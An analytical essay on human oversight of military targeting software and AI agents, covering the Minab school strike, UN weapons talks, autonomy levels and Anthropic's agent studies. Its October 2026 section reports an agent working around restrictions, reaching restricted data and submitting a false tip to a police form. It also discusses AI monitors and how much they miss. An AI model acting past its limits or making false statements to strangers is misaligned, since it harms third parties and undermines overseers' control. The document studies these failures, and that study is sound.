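American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Individual decisions could have taken longer, because many people worked on the targets at once and much of the planning came earlier. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time to review each target was "exceedingly small". The experiments on hiring and lending showed that people tend to defer to software even when they have more time.

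To save the school, the officer needed a separate source, such as a recent photograph or an internet search, and the authority to halt the strike. More time with the same file would not have helped, because its old label identified the building as military. The child-protection staff in the previous section had a separate source in the families' records.

Checking again would have been a small burden compared with the harm. If an analyst needs an hour to compare old and new images of a site and search for it online, 1,000 fixed targets take 1,000 hours, or one working day for 125 analysts. The warnings that CNN described were apparently too easy to ignore, but software could keep a building off the strike list unless someone had checked it recently. A mobile missile launcher may leave within an hour, so it would need a rule that allows a faster decision than for a fixed site such as a school.

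The law already demands something like this, since attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile years-old intelligence with that duty. Legal responsibility for the strike is less clear. A UN mission found grounds to believe that it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes, while Just Security argues that a mistake without intent falls well short of a war crime and that dereliction of duty is a more realistic charge. Having a person in the loop therefore does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for the deaths, which weakens one of the main arguments for requiring a person.

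The strike on the school in Minab does not show that people would do better without AI. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares it with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021. A program tasked with finding schools might well have found the one in Minab, since it had a website.

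The record does not yet support Arkin's prediction either. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* cites specialists who put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, though the software may have improved since those tests. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, reports that the American military says it cannot tell whether particular strikes relied on machine learning. Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare them with those that did not. To show that a system meets any human benchmark, the Pentagon would have to log the software's part in each strike and then investigate who died.

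### The UN decision and the dispute with Anthropic

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. They agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Experts can now start drafting rules, but the governments did not decide whether those rules will be legally binding.

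*'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening formal negotiations. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked that proposal, which one country can do because the treaty's members decide by consensus. According to ABC News, the United States, like Russia, wants fewer restrictions on developing such weapons.

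China has supported a ban in principle but defined the forbidden weapons very narrowly. In 2022 it proposed banning weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so they would give up little under the ban.

An AI supplier can also try to determine what role humans play in the use of force. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as Airwars reports, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026.

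Countries that want stricter rules could write a treaty outside the UN convention, as others did for landmines in 1997. They would not need Russia's consent, but the treaty would not bind the countries whose armies are most likely to use these weapons. Negotiations within the convention include those countries, but any of them can block an agreement.

In either case, the drafters will have to decide whether to cover software that only recommends targets. A treaty limited to weapons that attack without human approval would not have applied to the Minab strike if an officer approved it. A treaty could also require armies to check fixed targets against recent evidence before each attack, and to record what the software recommended and what the officer could see.

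## AI agents that act on computers without approval

Palantir's Maven recommends targets for an officer to approve, whereas an AI agent can act on its own recommendations. If someone asks a chatbot to arrange a business trip, it suggests flights, but an agent can plan the journey, search airline websites, log in to the company's travel account, pay for a ticket and email the itinerary to a client. It can also write and run code, for example to sort several hundred fares. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines an agent in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

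### Why agents have no crash rate

Regulators can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers by counting crashes per mile. AI agents' work has no standard unit like the mile. Suppose an agent takes one harmful action in every 10,000. About one task in 1,000 goes wrong if each task needs ten actions, but nearly one in ten does if each needs 1,000. The harmful action might be misfiling an invoice or emptying a bank account, so even an exact count would be a poor measure of the damage.

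Agents' tasks are also open-ended. A robotaxi's operational design domain limits it to certain roads and weather, but an agent with a web browser can reach millions of websites, and its next user may ask for something that no tester tried. A human benchmark is also hard to find. The natural comparison is a careful human assistant, but while police record crashes, nobody counts how often assistants email the wrong person or delete the wrong file.

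Most existing tests measure ability instead of safety. Anthropic cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In a success rate, an agent that fails by stopping to ask for help counts the same as one that fails by deleting a customer's files.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by what is left for the user to do. At each level, they imagine asking the same agent, with the same model and tools, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

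| Level | User's role | How the work gets done | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code | The user directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | Take over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the research but asks which topics to pursue and checks its references with the user | Comment, pause the agent or request changes |
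| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only for things like a password or confirmation of the report's format | Approve or refuse when asked |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, finds its own way past obstacles and delivers a finished report | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

An approver is a human in the loop only for the actions that need approval, while an observer is a human on the loop who can only switch the agent off.

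Feng and colleagues emphasize that the level is a design choice, because a company can make even a very capable agent stop and ask. Like the SAE levels for cars, their levels assign roles and do not measure safety. A level 4 agent with the password to a bank account may be more dangerous than a level 5 agent that can only use a calculator. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

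Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An outside body would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually add human involvement until the agent succeeded often enough. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

A buyer could use such a certificate to estimate how much supervision to expect, but it would be weak evidence of safety. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, not whether it will stop before doing something dangerous. According to the proposal itself, an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none.

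### How people supervise agents

Anthropic studied millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with about 750 sessions.

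Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The typical turn took 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Users who kept manual approval may not have been checking much. gu-log (2026), a blog summarising a post by Anthropic's engineers, reports that users instantly approved 93% of requests. The speed suggests that they approved out of habit, but as with the welfare office's caseworkers, only a test with planted bad requests would show how many they catch.

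The software developer Simon Willison thinks the problem is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them behave safely. Research on vigilance supports him, since people stop looking for mistakes that rarely occur. Anthropic now offers a mode in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions, though Willison notes that it would not have blocked 11% of the actions in one set of cases.

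Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather they ensure that people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its evidence supports only the first recommendation, because more interruptions do not show that users catch the dangerous actions. About a third of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing information, and 17% were because it was slow or doing too much.

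According to the study, agents are also unusually easy to supervise in programming because people can test code before they use it. Among customers who built their own agents, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which are the hardest to check. Both figures are upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes detected a human where there was none.

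### The October 2026 disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites and computers in ways the company did not intend. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and exceeded the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

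In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact details blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

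The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, CBS News reported. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. That seems a fair description of the damage, but in Philadelphia the damage was small because the tip went to spam. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

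Most of the cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a serious problem for the approver's role, because a level 4 agent is supposed to bring obstacles to the user. An agent that finds its own way past them can behave like a level 5 agent even though its developer designed it for level 4. Anthropic had found earlier that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Agents do stop and ask, but not reliably enough for this to be the only safeguard.

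Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). It is also changing its training to make agents less likely to act without approval. The suspension protects people from experiments they never agreed to, but tests on imitation websites may miss behaviour that appears only on the real web.

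### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue against developing agents that can write and run their own code beyond any limits people set. They think the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People checked the warning against other sources and found it was wrong, but a fully autonomous system might have launched a counterattack.

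The example is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, where one mistake could kill millions, but it is less clear how far that argument applies to everyday software. The people who caught the false alarm had a separate source of information, and whoever approved the Minab strike apparently had none. A user who knows only what the agent reports may add little safety by approving its actions.

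Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. The first is an agent working in a sealed environment where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world. The second is material so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse, which resembles the medical trials in which doctors using AI did worse than AI alone.

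A ban would also need a clear definition of "fully autonomous". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers classify agents, states that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. But one scale it describes reserves that label for systems that can do every task without oversight. By Feng's definition, an agent that runs by itself until someone switches it off is already at level 5. A ban on level 5 agents would cover harmless programs but miss a dangerous agent whose user approves everything it does. Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case if the ban covers only agents that nobody can confine or reliably stop.

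### Singapore's guidance and the American draft law

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before launch, and to have a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. It also warns of automation bias and advises companies to check regularly that human oversight works. Its advice is more specific than the EU's duty of "effective" oversight, but companies do not have to follow it.

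In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Liability works well for open-ended tasks because lawmakers do not have to predict what an agent might do or set an acceptable rate of mistakes. Developers pay for the harm their agents cause, so they have a reason to prevent it. But victims can claim compensation only if they know who harmed them. The Philadelphia tip was anonymous, and the police learned where it came from only because Anthropic told them. A liability law would work much better if it also required developers to report incidents quickly and agents to identify themselves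 when they contact strangers.

### Completing a task or governing society

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly debated whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans). Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

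Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

A driverless car decides when to brake, but its passenger chooses the destination and the state can withdraw its permit. An AI that governed would also choose the goals, and people might not be able to take the power back. Researchers could show that doctors made an AI's answers worse only because the researchers knew the right diagnosis. There is no known right answer to how much to tax people or whether to go to war. Someone who favours handing over power could argue that a superintelligent AI would decide better than people and that their corrections would only add mistakes, but researchers could not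 test that claim in the same way.

Many uses of agents fall between carrying out tasks and setting policy. Suppose a welfare office lets an agent settle 100,000 claims a year. Settling each claim is a task, but if the rules leave room for judgement, the agent in effect sets the policy on who gets help. Elected officials could keep control of that policy by reviewing the pattern of decisions and changing the agent's instructions, even if nobody approved individual claims.

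### Which actions should need approval

Having a person approve every action takes too long. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, the checks take more than eight hours. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person who approved only the irreversible actions would have eight to check each day. That would take four minutes, and the person would be more likely to read them properly.

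Whether an action can be undone is therefore a good starting point, but it is also important who would be harmed and how fast things happen:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who could be harmed | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a document that keeps old versions | Yes | The user | No approval |
| Delete the only copy of a customer database | No | The company and its customers | Approval |
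| Send a tip to the police | Hardly | Detectives, families, innocent people | Approval |
| Freeze a bank card during an apparent theft | Yes | The cardholder, briefly | Act first, then tell the cardholder |

Harm to others deserves more weight than harm to the user. Users who turn on automatic approval accept a risk to their own files, but they cannot accept a risk on a stranger's behalf. Companies should therefore not let users turn on automatic approval for actions that could seriously harm other people.

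Speed can be a reason for or against requiring approval. A thief may empty an account while an agent waits for permission to freeze the card, so an agent that can do nothing but freeze the card should do so at once. But an agent can also repeat a small mistake quickly. If it wrongly refunds £50 every second, it pays out £30,000 in ten minutes, and the company may never recover most of it. A limit on the number or total value of refunds would stop this without a person approving each one.

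The agent should not decide which actions are serious, since Feng and colleagues doubt that it can do so reliably. A company can build the approval rule into the tools, so that the payment system requires approval however the agent classifies the payment. The company can also make more actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or keeping deleted files for a month, and then require fewer approvals.

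The remaining approval requests should show what the person needs to judge them. A request that says only "Submit form?" is easy to approve without thinking. Most people would probably stop if it showed the full text of a murder tip and the name of the police department that would receive it. If people still approve too many of the harmful requests planted to test them, the agent should not be able to take that type of action at all.
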